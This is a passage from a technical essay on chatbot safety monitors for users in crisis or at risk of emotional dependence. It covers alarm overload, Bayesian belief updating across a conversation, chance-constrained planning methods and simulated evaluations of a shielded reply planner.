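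There is better evidence that the people who review alarms get overloaded. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 900 million people a week. With that many users, the monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would raise about 10 million alarms a week. If people spent five minutes reviewing each one, the company would need more than 21,000 full-time reviewers. A smaller team would have to rush its reviews or fall behind, and reviewing an alarm late can be as bad as missing the case entirely.

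Intrusion is harder to measure. A needless call can reveal to a parent or partner something the user had chosen to keep private, and nobody can undo that. Spittal and colleagues argue that even effective interventions must be proportionate in their intrusiveness and burden. They also worry that risk assessment can be falsely reassuring, and cite patients' complaints about impersonal tick-box exercises. A chatbot that answers every sad message with the same helpline text could provoke similar complaints.

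The most serious possibility is that users stop disclosing how they feel. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and who died by suicide. An alert to someone she trusted might have saved her, but if she had expected the chatbot to alert anyone, she might have told it nothing.

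Evidence from settings other than chatbots makes this concern plausible. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that stigmatising interactions can make people anxious about rejection and unwilling to disclose an illness. That work did not measure how users react to a banner or a call, and a banner seems much less likely than a call to make users stop talking.

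Some users already write in ways that a classifier can't interpret. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours stood for levels of risk. Stamatis and colleagues report that the safety classifier did not trigger when the user later wrote only in the code. This user may not have been trying to hide anything, but someone who feared a call to their family would have a good reason to write that way.

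Lost disclosures would also be hard to detect, because the measured miss rate leaves out users whose messages show no sign of crisis. If 300 of the 1,500 users in crisis stopped mentioning it for fear of an alert, the measured miss rate would stay at 10% while the true rate rose to 28%. The estimated share of users in crisis would fall from 0.15% to 0.12%, and the company could mistake this drop for an improvement.

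## Carrying uncertainty through a conversation

The cost rule takes the probability of crisis at a single moment as given. During a conversation, the monitor has to update its estimate of that probability with each new message. Mistakes in updating can turn well-calibrated scores for single messages into a badly wrong estimate. A small risk on each turn can also add up to a large one over the whole conversation.

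### Prediction and correction

Each update has two steps. Prediction allows for the chance that the user's state has changed since the last message, and correction then applies Bayes' rule to the new text. In the form that Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, use, with the symbols spelled out, the steps are:

predicted(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, action) × belief(s), summed over all states s

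new belief(s′) = P(text | s′) × predicted(s′) ÷ P(text)

P(s′ | s, action) is the transition probability from state s to state s′, and P(text | s′) is the observation model. Dividing by P(text), the sum of the numerators over all states, makes the new belief add up to 1.

If the user's emotional state stays fixed, the prediction step leaves the monitor's belief unchanged and only the correction step updates it. Suppose the monitor starts with a 1% belief that the user is in distress, and the user sends three messages, each nine times as likely from someone in distress as from anyone else. The odds of distress start at 1 to 99 and rise to 9 to 99, 81 to 99 and then 729 to 99, which are probabilities of 8.3%, 45% and 88%. Any one of these messages alone would raise the probability only to 8.3%, but together they make distress very likely.

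Prediction matters when time passes. If 5% of distressed users recover between messages and 0.05% of the others become distressed, a 45% probability that the user is distressed falls to about 43% by the next message. If the user comes back the next morning and half of distressed users recover overnight, the 45% falls instead to about 23%. The recovery and onset rates must also be consistent with the base rate of distress. If 1% of untroubled users became distressed between messages and 5% of distressed users recovered, one user in six would be distressed in the long run.

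This step is easy to leave out. Chattopadhayay and Halder report that an earlier version of their algorithm omitted it by mistake, which gives a wrong belief whenever the state can change. A monitor with that fault would treat a message from last week as if it had arrived a minute ago.

### One cue counted three times

Multiplying by nine three times is correct only if the messages are independent given the user's state. Suppose the user writes "this job is killing me", then "the commute is killing me too", then "honestly, killing me", and the classifier wrongly flags the phrase as a sign of despair each time. The second and third messages show only that this user likes the phrase, which the monitor could have inferred from the first. The monitor should therefore multiply by nine only once, and the belief should stay near 8.3%.

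| After message | Belief if the messages are independent | Belief if they repeat one cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 45% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 88% | 8.3% |

On the illustrative ladder of interventions, contacting another person required a probability of 40%, so the monitor would call a relative of the user after the second complaint about work.

The error comes from the observation model. Suppose 45% of distressed users and 5% of other users use the phrase in every message, and the rest never use it. The chance of seeing it in three messages in a row is then 45% for distressed users and 5% for others, a ratio of nine. A model that treats the messages as independent cubes both figures and gets 9.1% and 0.0125%, a ratio of 729. Checking calibration on single messages wouldn't reveal the error, because the ratio of nine is correct for each one.

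Real conversations probably fall between the two columns. If the second and third messages each contribute a ratio of 1.5 instead of nine, the belief ends at 17%. The error can also push the belief far too low, for example when a user writes "I'm fine" three times out of politeness. A classifier that rereads the whole transcript at every turn causes the same problem if the monitor multiplies its outputs, because the first message contributes to every score.

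A designer can address this by making the probability of each text depend on the earlier texts as well as the state, or by adding the habit to the hidden state, so that the monitor also estimates whether this user tends to exaggerate. Both require labelled conversations, which are much scarcer than labelled messages. At the least, the designer should test whether the belief is calibrated at, say, the thirtieth turn, using one label per conversation.

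### How risk adds up over turns

Suppose a designer limits the chance of a harmful event to 5% on each turn. If the turns are independent, the chance of getting through 30 of them without harm is 0.95^30, or 21.5%, so the chance of at least one harmful event is 78.5%. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) measures the risk of a robot's whole plan in this way, as one minus the expected product of the chances of surviving each step.

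The turns of one conversation are unlikely to be independent, because they involve the same person and the same classifier. If the monitor fails a given user on every turn or on none, a 5% risk per turn is still a 5% risk overall. If its failures never coincide, the overall risk could reach 100% over 20 turns. So the designer can infer very little about the risk over a conversation from a limit per turn without knowing how the failures are related.

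Under the union bound, the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the probabilities of failure on each turn, however the failures are related. To keep the probability of any failure over 30 turns to at most 5%, the designer can limit each turn to 5% ÷ 30, or about 0.167%. If the turns were known to be independent, the limit could be 0.171%, which is only slightly looser. The union bound can be much stricter than necessary when the failures mostly fall on the same users.

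The designer can treat the 5% as a risk budget and divide it unequally among turns. If 29 ordinary turns use 0.1% each, 2.1% remains for the one turn when the user discloses something serious and every possible reply carries some risk.

Giving every turn the same allowance also requires a limit on the number of turns. At 0.167% per turn, the bound is 5% after 30 turns but 10% after 60. Shrinking allowances can cover a conversation of any length. If turn t gets an allowance of 5% ÷ [t × (t + 1)], the first turn gets 2.5%, the second gets 0.83%, and the total never exceeds 5%. But by turn 30 the allowance is about 0.005%, far below the share of users in crisis, so a monitor guaranteed not to leave people in crisis unaided would have to intervene with nearly everyone.

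### A bound on the whole conversation or a new one each turn

Instead of setting one budget for the whole conversation, the designer can renew the bound at every turn, so that the risk from that turn to the end is always at most 5%. This protects a user whose situation worsens midway, but it does not by itself limit the total risk. The monitor could adopt a plan that takes a 5% risk now and none later, and if nothing goes wrong, replace it at the next turn with another plan of the same kind. Each plan meets the bound when the monitor adopts it, but over 30 independent turns the total risk is again 78.5%.

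To keep the total probability of harm across a conversation at δ, the monitor must count the risk from earlier turns. If a turn with risk r ends without harm, the allowed risk for the rest of the conversation is (δ − r) ÷ (1 − r). With a 5% limit and a 2% risk on the first turn, about 3.1% remains.

*Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) also points out that a monitor that plans only a few turns ahead can satisfy the bound over those turns and still have no guarantee of a safe option afterwards. A chatbot could calm a user for three turns with promises of help it can't provide, and on the fourth have no good reply left. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) describes a related problem. If the monitor will renew the bound later but ignores this when it plans, it may choose its current action expecting to follow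 it with one that the renewed bound will rule out.

### The chance-constrained POMDP

A chance-constrained POMDP puts the bound into the planning problem itself. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, state the problem as choosing a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every belief, so as to

maximise the expected total reward, subject to P(a failure at any turn | starting belief) ≤ Δ

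The reward might be the conversation's usefulness to the user minus the irritation caused by needless interventions. Δ has the same role as δ, the stated level. The designer has to choose Δ and define failure, but doesn't have to decide how many needless banners one missed crisis is worth, as the cost thresholds required.

Moss and colleagues define failure by pairs of states and actions, which suits a monitor because "in crisis and no intervention" can count as a failure while "in crisis and helpline shown" does not. If crisis alone were the failure, one message that raised the estimated probability of crisis to 45% would put every plan over a 5% limit.

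The left side of the constraint is the execution risk, meaning the probability that the plan fails at some point from now on. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) derives a way to compute it backwards from the last turn, for states the planner can see:

risk now = r + (1 − r) × Σ P(next state) × risk from the next state

Here r is the chance of failure on the present turn, and on the last turn the risk is r. When the state is hidden, the calculation uses beliefs instead of states and carries forward only the part of the belief in which no failure has happened yet. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* observes that the planner needs two forecasts of future observations, one for the constraint and one for the reward, because the reward calculation also includes cases in which a failure has happened.

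Suppose a plan has a 2% risk on this turn. The user then has an 80% chance of writing something calm, after which the remaining risk is 1%, and a 20% chance of writing something alarming, after which it is 10%. The execution risk is 2% + 98% × (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%), or about 4.7%. This plan satisfies a 5% bound on the whole conversation, but it fails if the same bound is reapplied at every turn, because the remaining risk after an alarming message is 10%.

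The same work proposes a constraint that limits how many conversations may turn dangerous. With probability at least 1 − ε over the possible observations, every belief throughout the conversation must give the safe states at least a set probability. A designer can no longer offset a few very dangerous conversations against many safe ones.

### How RAO* searches for a plan

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought methods for solving POMDPs from operations research into artificial intelligence, but exact solutions are seldom practical. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that the problem is PSPACE-hard for a fixed number of turns, so nobody knows an efficient general method. With no limit on the number of turns, no algorithm can solve every case.

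Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) introduced RAO*, a search method for the chance-constrained version. The search starts from the current belief. For each action, it lists the possible observations and computes the belief each would produce, then repeats this from each new belief. If a monitor has four actions and its classifier has three possible outputs, each belief leads to 12 others, and ten turns lead to about 62 billion.

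RAO* therefore explores only part of this graph. It uses an optimistic estimate of future reward to steer the search towards promising branches. It also estimates risk, never above the true value, and discards any branch whose estimate breaks the constraint, because the true risk must break it too. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes the same procedure for a self-driving car, which at each level takes the action with the highest expected reward among those that meet the constraint. A completed search returns the best policy of its kind for a fixed number of turns.

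If the search is incomplete, a branch can pass the risk test and still violate the constraint, because the low estimate of its risk may be much too low. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example in which RAO* stops before exploring one state and counts the risk from it as zero. RAO* can then choose an action whose true risk is 3/4, although the limit is 2/3. A chatbot has a second or two to answer, so a monitor built on RAO* would often have to stop the search early.

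The constraint is difficult partly because it links all the branches. Taking less risk if the user calms down allows more risk if the user does not, so the planner can't settle one branch without knowing the others. Ayton and Williams remove this dependence with a condition that their planner, Vulcan, checks on each sequence of events separately. The condition is strict enough that any plan built from passing sequences meets the overall bound. Vulcan handled a problem with more than 10 trillion states in three minutes, with slightly lower reward. But it assumes that the planner can see the state, so a monitor that must infer the user's emotional state could not use it unchanged.

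RAO* also requires a finite list of observations. A monitor would have to reduce everything a user might type to a few classifier outputs, and the bound would then depend on how often each output occurs in each hidden state.

### How ConstrainedZero learns the failure probability

ConstrainedZero replaces much of the search with a neural network. The network takes a summary of the belief and returns which actions look promising, how much reward to expect, and the probability of failure from that point on. Moss and colleagues train it on simulated episodes. If an episode contains a failure, they label every step up to that point "failure", so the network learns to predict later failure from early beliefs.

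At run time, the program simulates possible futures from the current belief for a few steps and uses the network to estimate the risk after that. It combines the failure probability p at the present step with the estimate p′ for the future as p + (1 − p) × p′, which assumes that the two failures are independent. When the same hidden distress causes both, the formula overstates the total risk. If p and p′ are both 5% and concern exactly the same users, the true risk is 5%, but the formula gives 9.75%. The method can also multiply the future term by a discount factor, which lowers the estimate if it is below 1.

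The program permits an action only if its estimated failure probability is below a threshold, which starts at the target Δ. The threshold rises if the estimate for the action just examined exceeds it, and otherwise falls by a smaller amount. The limit the program enforces never drops below Δ, but it can rise above Δ so that at least one action is always available. A monitor using this rule would relax its stated level in the conversations where no option looks safe.

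In tests, the method still came close to its targets. The table shows the share of 100 simulated runs that failed on each of three tasks.

| Task | Target | ConstrainedZero | Same method, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one's position in the dark | 1% | 1% | 66% |
| Avoiding an aircraft collision | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Storing carbon dioxide underground | 5% | 5% | 69% |

Moss and colleagues suggest that a fixed limit does so much worse than one that can loosen because it ignores the outcomes of the program's own actions. The figures are less precise than they look, because one failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate above 5%.

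These measurements don't prove a bound. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that approximations may cause deviations from the target. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that the network learns from simulated data, so the size of its error on real data is unknown. This objection matters most for a monitor, because a failure probability learned from simulated users would inherit every mistake in the simulation.

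### What existing designs carry from turn to turn

*Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) comes closest to a working POMDP for a user's emotions, though it uses video of faces, not text. While a language model's answer appears on the screen, Aura uses a webcam to update a belief over whether the user is engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. It can change style in the middle of an answer, such as by using simpler words or giving a concrete example. To avoid switching back and forth too quickly, it changes style only when the evidence persists, then waits at least three seconds before changing again.

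In a study of 20 people, interactions averaged 73 seconds with Aura, 93 with GPT-4o and 100 with the unmodified Llama 3 model on which Aura runs. Eleven participants liked Aura best. These results don't establish that Aura's belief about the user's emotional state was right. Schuchert and Holz fitted the transition and observation models to 24,929 sessions written by GPT-4o, so the belief reflects how confusion and boredom develop in those sessions. Aura also smooths its readings over time, so successive observations share data, and a Bayesian update that treats them as separate evidence risks the repeated-cue error. Aura's reward penalises unpleasant states, but the system has no safety bound on how often they occur, which is reasonable when the worst outcome is that a student gets bored.

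*Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) describes a therapy chatbot, for use under a clinician's supervision, that carries a weighted average of emotion scores through the conversation. A language model scores each message from 0 to 1 on six emotions. After each message, the session score becomes 0.6 times the new score plus 0.4 times the old session score. At the end of a session, the chatbot updates a long-term score, which is 40% the session score and 60% the previous long-term score.

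Averaging behaves differently from Bayes' rule. If the average starts below 0.6, three messages that each score 0.6 for sadness cannot raise it above 0.6. This limits the error from counting a repeated cue more than once, but it also prevents three independent signs of distress from adding up. Earlier messages also lose their influence quickly. If the average starts at 0.2, a message that scores 0.9 raises it to 0.62, and two ordinary messages at 0.1 bring it down to 0.18. The average is not a probability, so it cannot be used in a chance constraint.

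For safety, Kamber and colleagues use a separate classifier rather than the average. It checks each message for signs of crisis, and if it finds any, the system ends the conversation, shows emergency numbers and stays locked until a clinician has reviewed the case. The classifier checks only the current message, so it could miss a user whose despair emerges gradually over twenty mild ones. The other analyses run while the system is composing its reply, so their results for one message first affect the reply to the next.

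A controller can also do without a belief. In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to estimate, from recent history, how likely each action is to lead to a safety violation soon. The controller considers only actions below a risk threshold, and if there are none, it takes the least risky action. On simulated patients with diabetes, it kept adults' blood sugar in the target range 82.0% of the time, more than a POMDP planner did, and took about 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 62 for the planner. The planner was better at avoiding dangerously low blood sugar in adolescents.

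A monitor of this kind would estimate the risk of staying silent, showing a banner or asking a question directly from the last few messages. It wouldn't need to assume that messages are independent, and with enough training conversations it could learn that a repeated phrase adds little evidence. But outcomes to train on are harder to get than in insulin dosing. A glucose sensor shows within hours how a dose turned out, even though insulin acts with a delay, while a chatbot company may never learn what happened to a user who logged off. A short-term estimate also doesn't cover risks that build up slowly.

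The Belief-State Engine keeps the belief entirely outside the language model. A separate program carries out the prediction and correction steps, and the language model that chooses the action receives only the resulting probabilities, not the record of what happened. Two histories that produce the same belief therefore lead to the same choice, whereas a model that reads the transcript may choose differently because of its wording.

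Chattopadhayay and Halder tested this on a puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Without an explicit belief about the tiger's location, GPT-4o opened a door after listening once in every game and succeeded in 32 of 40. When it kept a belief in its own words, the results were the same. When it was given the calculated probabilities, it listened 1.45 times on average and succeeded in 38 games. Opening a door at 85% confidence loses 6.5 points on average. A second matching sound raises confidence to 97%, at which point opening the door gains 6.7 points on average.

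On a larger problem, a simulated attack on a computer network, the total rewards did not clearly differ. The puzzle also gives the program the exact reliability of each sound, and no designer has such figures for signs of human sadness. A chatbot must also see the conversation to answer it, so only the choice of intervention could work this way.

### Asking a question to buy information

A monitor can gather evidence for its next decision by asking the user a question. The question is also a form of help, but it irritates the user somewhat.

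The user who wrote "I'm just tired of everything" has a 17% probability of being in crisis. As before, the illustrative losses are 400 units for calling a relative needlessly and 600 for failing to make a needed call. Asking the user about suicidal thoughts adds a loss of 5 units. We assume that 80% of people in crisis would answer "yes", and that the monitor would also interpret the answers of 2% of the others as "yes".

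| Option | Expected cost | Chance of a crisis with no call |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 17% × 600 = 102 | 17% |
| Call now | 83% × 400 = 332 | 0% |
| Ask, and call only after "yes" | 5 + 83% × 2% × 400 + 17% × 20% × 600 = 32 | 3.4% |

Asking has less than a third of the expected loss of waiting and less than a tenth of that of calling. It helps only because the answer can change what the monitor does. A "yes" raises the probability of crisis to 89%, which justifies calling, and a "no" lowers it to 4%.

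A chance constraint leads to the same choice here. A 5% limit on crises that get no call rules out waiting but allows both asking and calling, and asking has a much lower expected loss than calling.

The result depends heavily on how honestly people answer, and many people with suicidal thoughts never tell anyone. If only 30% of those in crisis would say "yes", the expected loss from asking rises to 83 units, still below that of waiting. Asking remains worthwhile as long as more than about 11% would say "yes". But 11.9% of such users would be in crisis and get no call, so asking no longer satisfies the constraint, and the monitor would have to call everyone immediately. If the monitor still assumed 80%, it would calculate a 4% risk after a "no" when the true figure was 13%.

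Asking twice brings back the repeated-cue error. If the monitor treats a second "no" as new evidence, its belief falls from 4% to 0.8%. But someone who hid the truth the first time will probably hide it again, in which case the second answer adds nothing and the belief should stay at 4%.

### Why QMDP undervalues asking

Many systems use a shortcut called QMDP, from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. The designer first works out the value of each action in each state as if the state were always visible. At run time the program averages these values using the current belief:

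value(action) = Σ belief(s) × value(s, action)

This is fast, but it assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. In the example, the program calculates as if waiting one turn will reveal whether the user is in crisis, so that it can then call exactly the people who need it. Waiting therefore appears to cost nothing, while asking costs 5 units and calling now costs 332, so the program waits. The next turn provides no new information, the belief is still 17%, and the same calculation favours waiting again. The program keeps waiting until the user leaves, at a real expected cost of 102 units. QMDP values a question that only provides information at the value of waiting minus the cost of asking, so it never asks one.

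Aura uses QMDP, which does little harm there because Aura's webcam delivers new evidence whatever it does, and none of its actions is a question. A crisis monitor with the same planner would never ask about suicidal thoughts, even if asking were one of its available actions. RAO* and ConstrainedZero avoid this problem because they consider how each possible answer would change the belief before they choose an action. However, they can value the question correctly only if the assumed rates of honest answers are right.

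## A chatbot planner that bounds the risk of emotional dependence

Picano and Niyato's planner in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling* is designed to keep a user from becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The design includes every part of a guarantee, from the observation model to the stated level. Nearly all of its numbers have a traceable source, but some come from measurements of something quite different from what the planner needs. Another version of the work, *Sampling Safe Futures* (2026), has a smaller simulation and describes many of the design choices.

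### Stages, replies and cues

The planner places each user's relationship with the chatbot at one of five stages.

| Stage | Name | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Instrumental use | Uses the chatbot as a tool |
| 1 | Animating projection | Treats it as having an inner life, for example by naming it |
| 2 | Introjection | Gives it a settled role and adapts to that role, for example by seeking its advice |
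| 3 | Attention trap | Becomes attached, makes vulnerable disclosures and lets the chats spill into daily life |
| 4 | Role displacement | Replaces human relationships with it and interprets reality through it |

Only stage 4 counts as harm. The scale comes from *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI* (Maeda and Buening, 2026). Maeda and Buening would probably object to this use of it, because they criticise treating such harms as malfunctions to fix by technical optimisation. They contrast that with an approach that relies on outside regulators.

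At each turn the planner chooses a kind of reply, and a language model writes it. Each kind has an assumed usefulness and an assumed effect on the user. The last column below follows from two settings, a 6% chance of moving up a stage after a task-oriented reply and a chance 7.4 times as high after a reply that reinforces companionship. The other kinds are evenly spaced on the same scale. The figures are for a user of ordinary susceptibility.

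| Reply | Usefulness | Chance that the user moves up a stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce companionship | 1.00 | 44% |
| Validate the user | 0.80 | 16% |
| Stay on the task | 0.60 | 6% |
| Challenge the user's claims | 0.45 | 2.2% |
| Redirect the user to other people | 0.25 | 0.8% |

Users can also move back a stage. The chance of this is about one in eight per turn after a task-oriented reply, and higher after a protective one. The planner redirects the user when no other reply is safe enough.

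To estimate the stage, a small language model checks each message for four yes-or-no cues: whether the user attributes an inner life to the chatbot, treats it as a social partner, discloses something vulnerable, or puts it in the place of other people. The observation model treats the cues as independent once the stage is known, so a user who habitually thanks the chatbot as if it were a friend could push the belief too high, like the user who kept writing "killing me".

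Three candidate user models run side by side. They differ in how readily the user moves between stages, and each takes its cue probabilities from a different language model reading the same messages. Each candidate keeps its own belief about the user's stage, so after the same confession of loneliness, one might assign a fairly high probability to stage 2 while another slightly favours stage 3.

### Calculating the certificate

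The planner considers plans of two replies. With five kinds of reply there are 25 such plans, and the calculation assumes that six turns of the fallback follow each one, which makes eight turns in all. For each candidate, the program works out the probability that the user is not at stage 4 now and does not reach it during those eight turns. It then takes the lowest of the three results:

safety of a plan = min over candidates of Σ belief(s) × P(no stage 4 in eight turns | s, plan)

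The planner allows a reply if at least one plan that starts with it has a safety of 1 − δ or more. The table shows an invented case in which the plan is to validate the user twice.

| Candidate | Belief in stages 0–1, 2, 3 and 4 | Chance of avoiding stage 4 from each | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70%, 25%, 5%, 0% | 1.00, 0.99, 0.90, 0 | 0.99 |
| B | 50%, 35%, 14%, 1% | 1.00, 0.98, 0.85, 0 | 0.96 |
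| C | 40%, 40%, 18%, 2% | 0.99, 0.96, 0.78, 0 | 0.92 |

The plan's safety is 0.92, the lowest figure among the three candidates, which comes from candidate C. The plan fails at a δ of 5% and passes at a δ of 20%. If validating the user once and then redirecting them raises C's chances to 1.00, 0.99 and 0.90, the safety under C rises to 0.96. Validation is then allowed now even at a δ of 5%, as long as the other two candidates also give at least 0.95.

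The chance of avoiding stage 4 depends only on the stage, the plan and the candidate, so the program computes it for all 375 combinations before the conversation starts. At each turn, it then only has to update three beliefs and take weighted averages.

If even one candidate gives a probability above δ that the user is already at stage 4, no plan can pass the rule, because every plan counts as failed if the user is at that stage. The planner then sends the fallback without a certificate.

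The certificate applies to a real user only under two assumptions. First, one of the three candidates must correctly describe how replies move the user between stages and how often each cue appears at each stage. Second, that candidate's belief must have started from the right probabilities. The simulation meets the second assumption because every relationship begins at stage 0. A real user might arrive at stage 3 after months with another chatbot, and a belief that began with certainty about stage 0 would take some time to become accurate.

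If both assumptions hold, the proof shows that after any allowed reply there is at least one way to continue that keeps the chance of reaching stage 4 within eight turns at or below δ. This guarantee is cautious in one respect, because the plans are fixed in advance and a chatbot that reacts to new cues could often keep the risk lower.

But the planner plans again after every message, and its next choice may use up the safety margin that the six fallback turns were supposed to provide. As with other renewed bounds, more than a fraction δ of 30-turn conversations can therefore end in harm even when the guarantee holds.

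### Choosing among the allowed replies

Several replies often pass the test, so the planner ranks them using a generative flow network, a neural network trained to generate samples with probability proportional to a score. Each sample is a plan, and its score is higher when the plan is useful and likely to keep the user below stage 4. The planner draws 64 plans and picks the reply that the most plans start with. It therefore favours a reply with many good continuations over a reply with a single excellent one.

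The certificate does not depend on this network. The program blocks forbidden plans before the network can sample them, so a badly trained network would choose poorly among allowed replies but could not choose a forbidden one. With only 25 plans, a program can calculate the ranking exactly by checking each one. The network becomes useful when longer plans or more kinds of reply make the list too long to check in full.

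A simpler method, the one-step or "myopic" shield, applies the same test and sends the most useful reply that passes. In this simulation, the most useful replies also deepen dependence fastest, so the shield lets the user's dependence rise as far as the test permits and then has to bring it back down. *Sampling Safe Futures* reports that the one-step shield ran out of allowed replies more often than any other method.

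### Simulated harm

Picano and Niyato compared the planner with the one-step shield and with a filter that uses only the latest message and blocks any reply that might lead to stage 4 on the next turn. They ran 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns for each method and counted those that reached stage 4 at any point.

| Method | Conversations that reached stage 4 |
|---|---|
| Planner with two-step plans, δ = 5% | 16 (2.67%) |
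| Message-only filter | 16 (2.67%) |
| One-step shield, δ = 5% | 38 (6.33%) |
| One-step shield, δ = 20% | 190 (31.67%) |
| Always the most useful reply | 599 (99.83%) |

The planner clearly beat the one-step shield. With 600 runs each, the planner's true rate in this simulation is probably between 1.6% and 4.3%, and the shield's between 4.6% and 8.6%. Both methods used the same certificate, so the difference comes entirely from how they chose among the allowed replies.

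The shield exceeded its stated level in both results, with 6.33% against 5% and 31.67% against 20%. Neither result breaks the guarantee, because the guarantee does not cover 30 turns. But a company that relied on it to tell users the risk was "at most 20%" would mislead them. The planner also exceeded its level in *Sampling Safe Futures*, where about 20% of its conversations reached stage 4 with δ at 10%.

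The planner's weakest result is its tie with the message-only filter, which has no candidate models and makes no plans. One reason for the tie is that simulated users move one stage at a time. They can reach stage 4 only from stage 3, so a filter that recognises stage 3 needs to look only one turn ahead. In *Sampling Safe Futures*, the planner led to less harm than the filter, but the two were close when Picano and Niyato compared them at equal usefulness. Real people may not move through the stages in order. Someone who has just lost a partner could go from using a chatbot for recipes to confiding in nobody else within a few days, and a filter that waits for stage 3 might get no chance to act.

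Planning helped most when Picano and Niyato weakened the fallback. This makes sense because a strong fallback can still move a user back from stage 3, so letting the user drift there adds little risk. Suppose that on each turn at stage 3, the fallback has a 50% chance of moving the user back and a 0.8% chance of letting them reach stage 4. The chance that they reach stage 4 before moving back is 0.8 ÷ 50.8, or 1.6%. If a weaker fallback has a 12.5% chance of moving the user back and a 4% chance of letting them reach stage 4, that chance rises to 4 ÷ 16.5, or 24%. The planner then has to look ahead to keep the user from reaching stage 3.

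Nobody knows which case is closer to reality. In the fallback, the chatbot suggests that the user talk to a friend or relative, but a user at stage 4 has by definition replaced those people with the chatbot. Many such users may well ignore the suggestion, so the weaker-fallback results may be more relevant.

### Safe replies from wrong estimates

The planner's estimate of the user's most probable stage was wrong on 44.1% of turns, yet harm stayed low. The method that always sent the most useful reply estimated the user's stage most accurately, with errors on only 16.4% of turns, but it led to harm in 599 of its 600 conversations.

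The second figure is probably due to which stages users spend their time in. A user who receives only companionship has a 44% chance of moving up at each turn, so climbing four stages takes about nine turns. The user then spends most of the conversation at or near stage 4, where strong cues make the stage easy to guess. A successful planner keeps users in the lower and middle stages, which are harder to tell apart.

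Wrong estimates did little damage because the planner uses the whole belief, under the least favourable of the three candidates, rather than acting on its best guess. Suppose the belief is 45% for stage 1, 40% for stage 2 and 15% for stage 3, and the user is really at stage 2. The best guess is wrong, but the calculation gives stage 2 nearly as much weight as stage 1, and in most cases the same replies would pass for both. An error matters when it hides a stage that needs a different reply, such as when the user is at stage 3 but the belief under every candidate puts almost all its weight on stage 1.

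Most emotion-recognition studies report the share of states identified correctly, but the most harmful method in this simulation scored highest on that measure. Counting only the errors that change which replies are allowed would be a more useful way to compare monitors. The result doesn't show that a planner can tolerate every wrong estimate, though, because the candidate models in the simulation were never very far from the users they described.

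The planner had no allowed reply and sent the fallback on 5.1% of turns, an average of about 1.5 turns per 30-turn conversation. The guarantee does not cover those turns, which occur when the user is in serious danger according to at least one candidate. A company that adopted this design should report the percentage of fallback turns next to δ, since a stricter δ makes them more common.

### Where the simulated users come from

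The simulated user in these conversations is a random process, not a language model. It moves between the five stages with set probabilities and produces cues instead of sentences. *Sampling Safe Futures* simulates three types of user, with low, medium and high susceptibility. Their cues occur at the rates measured when Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, read the collection of test messages. The planner's three candidates use readings by three other small models, so no candidate matches the simulated users exactly.

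That is a fairer test than drawing the users from the candidates, because it breaks the assumption that one candidate is correct. But the mismatch is mild. The users and the candidates share the five stages, the rule that nobody skips a stage, the settings for the effect of each reply and the collection of messages. The simulation can show that the planner works under a somewhat different reading of the cues, but not how it would perform with people whose dependence develops in some other way.

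One language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote all 1,500 messages in the collection, 100 for each combination of stage and user type. Picano and Niyato generated the collection because they knew of no public dataset that labels messages by relationship stage. Each message's label is the stage the model was told to write from, so it is neither a first-party label nor a reader's judgement. In stage 1, the user is supposed to treat the chatbot as having an inner life, but in one of the messages for that stage the user asks for help choosing between a museum exhibit and a film.

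When Phi-3.5-mini was asked to name the intended stage for a sample of the messages, it was right 45% of the time, against 20% by chance, and within one stage 83% of the time. Two of the models that extracted cues for the candidates agreed only moderately, with kappa between 0.27 and 0.54 depending on the cue. Picano and Niyato regard the weak signal as realistic, since users rarely spell out their relationship with a chatbot and the planner is meant to accumulate evidence over many turns. That is reasonable, but accumulating evidence helps only if the cue probabilities are right, and these are based on Qwen's simulation of how dependent users write.

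The researchers also checked cue extraction on 177 real messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Language models again supplied the labels, and the paper gives no accuracy figure. Even a perfect score would have shown only that models agree on which cues a message contains. The observation model needs evidence linking cues to stages, which this check could not provide.

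### Where the rates of change come from

Picano and Niyato assume a 6% chance that a user moves up a stage after a task-oriented reply, and they acknowledge that the literature doesn't report such a rate. Every other chance of moving up scales with it. If the true rate were 12%, a reply that challenges a user at stage 3 would carry a 4.4% risk on the first turn alone, leaving little of a 5% limit for the other seven turns.

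The candidates give little protection against an error of that size, because their susceptibility and recovery settings differ from the central values by at most 25%. That range is also an assumption. A user who escalates twice as readily as the central model predicts would almost certainly fall outside it.

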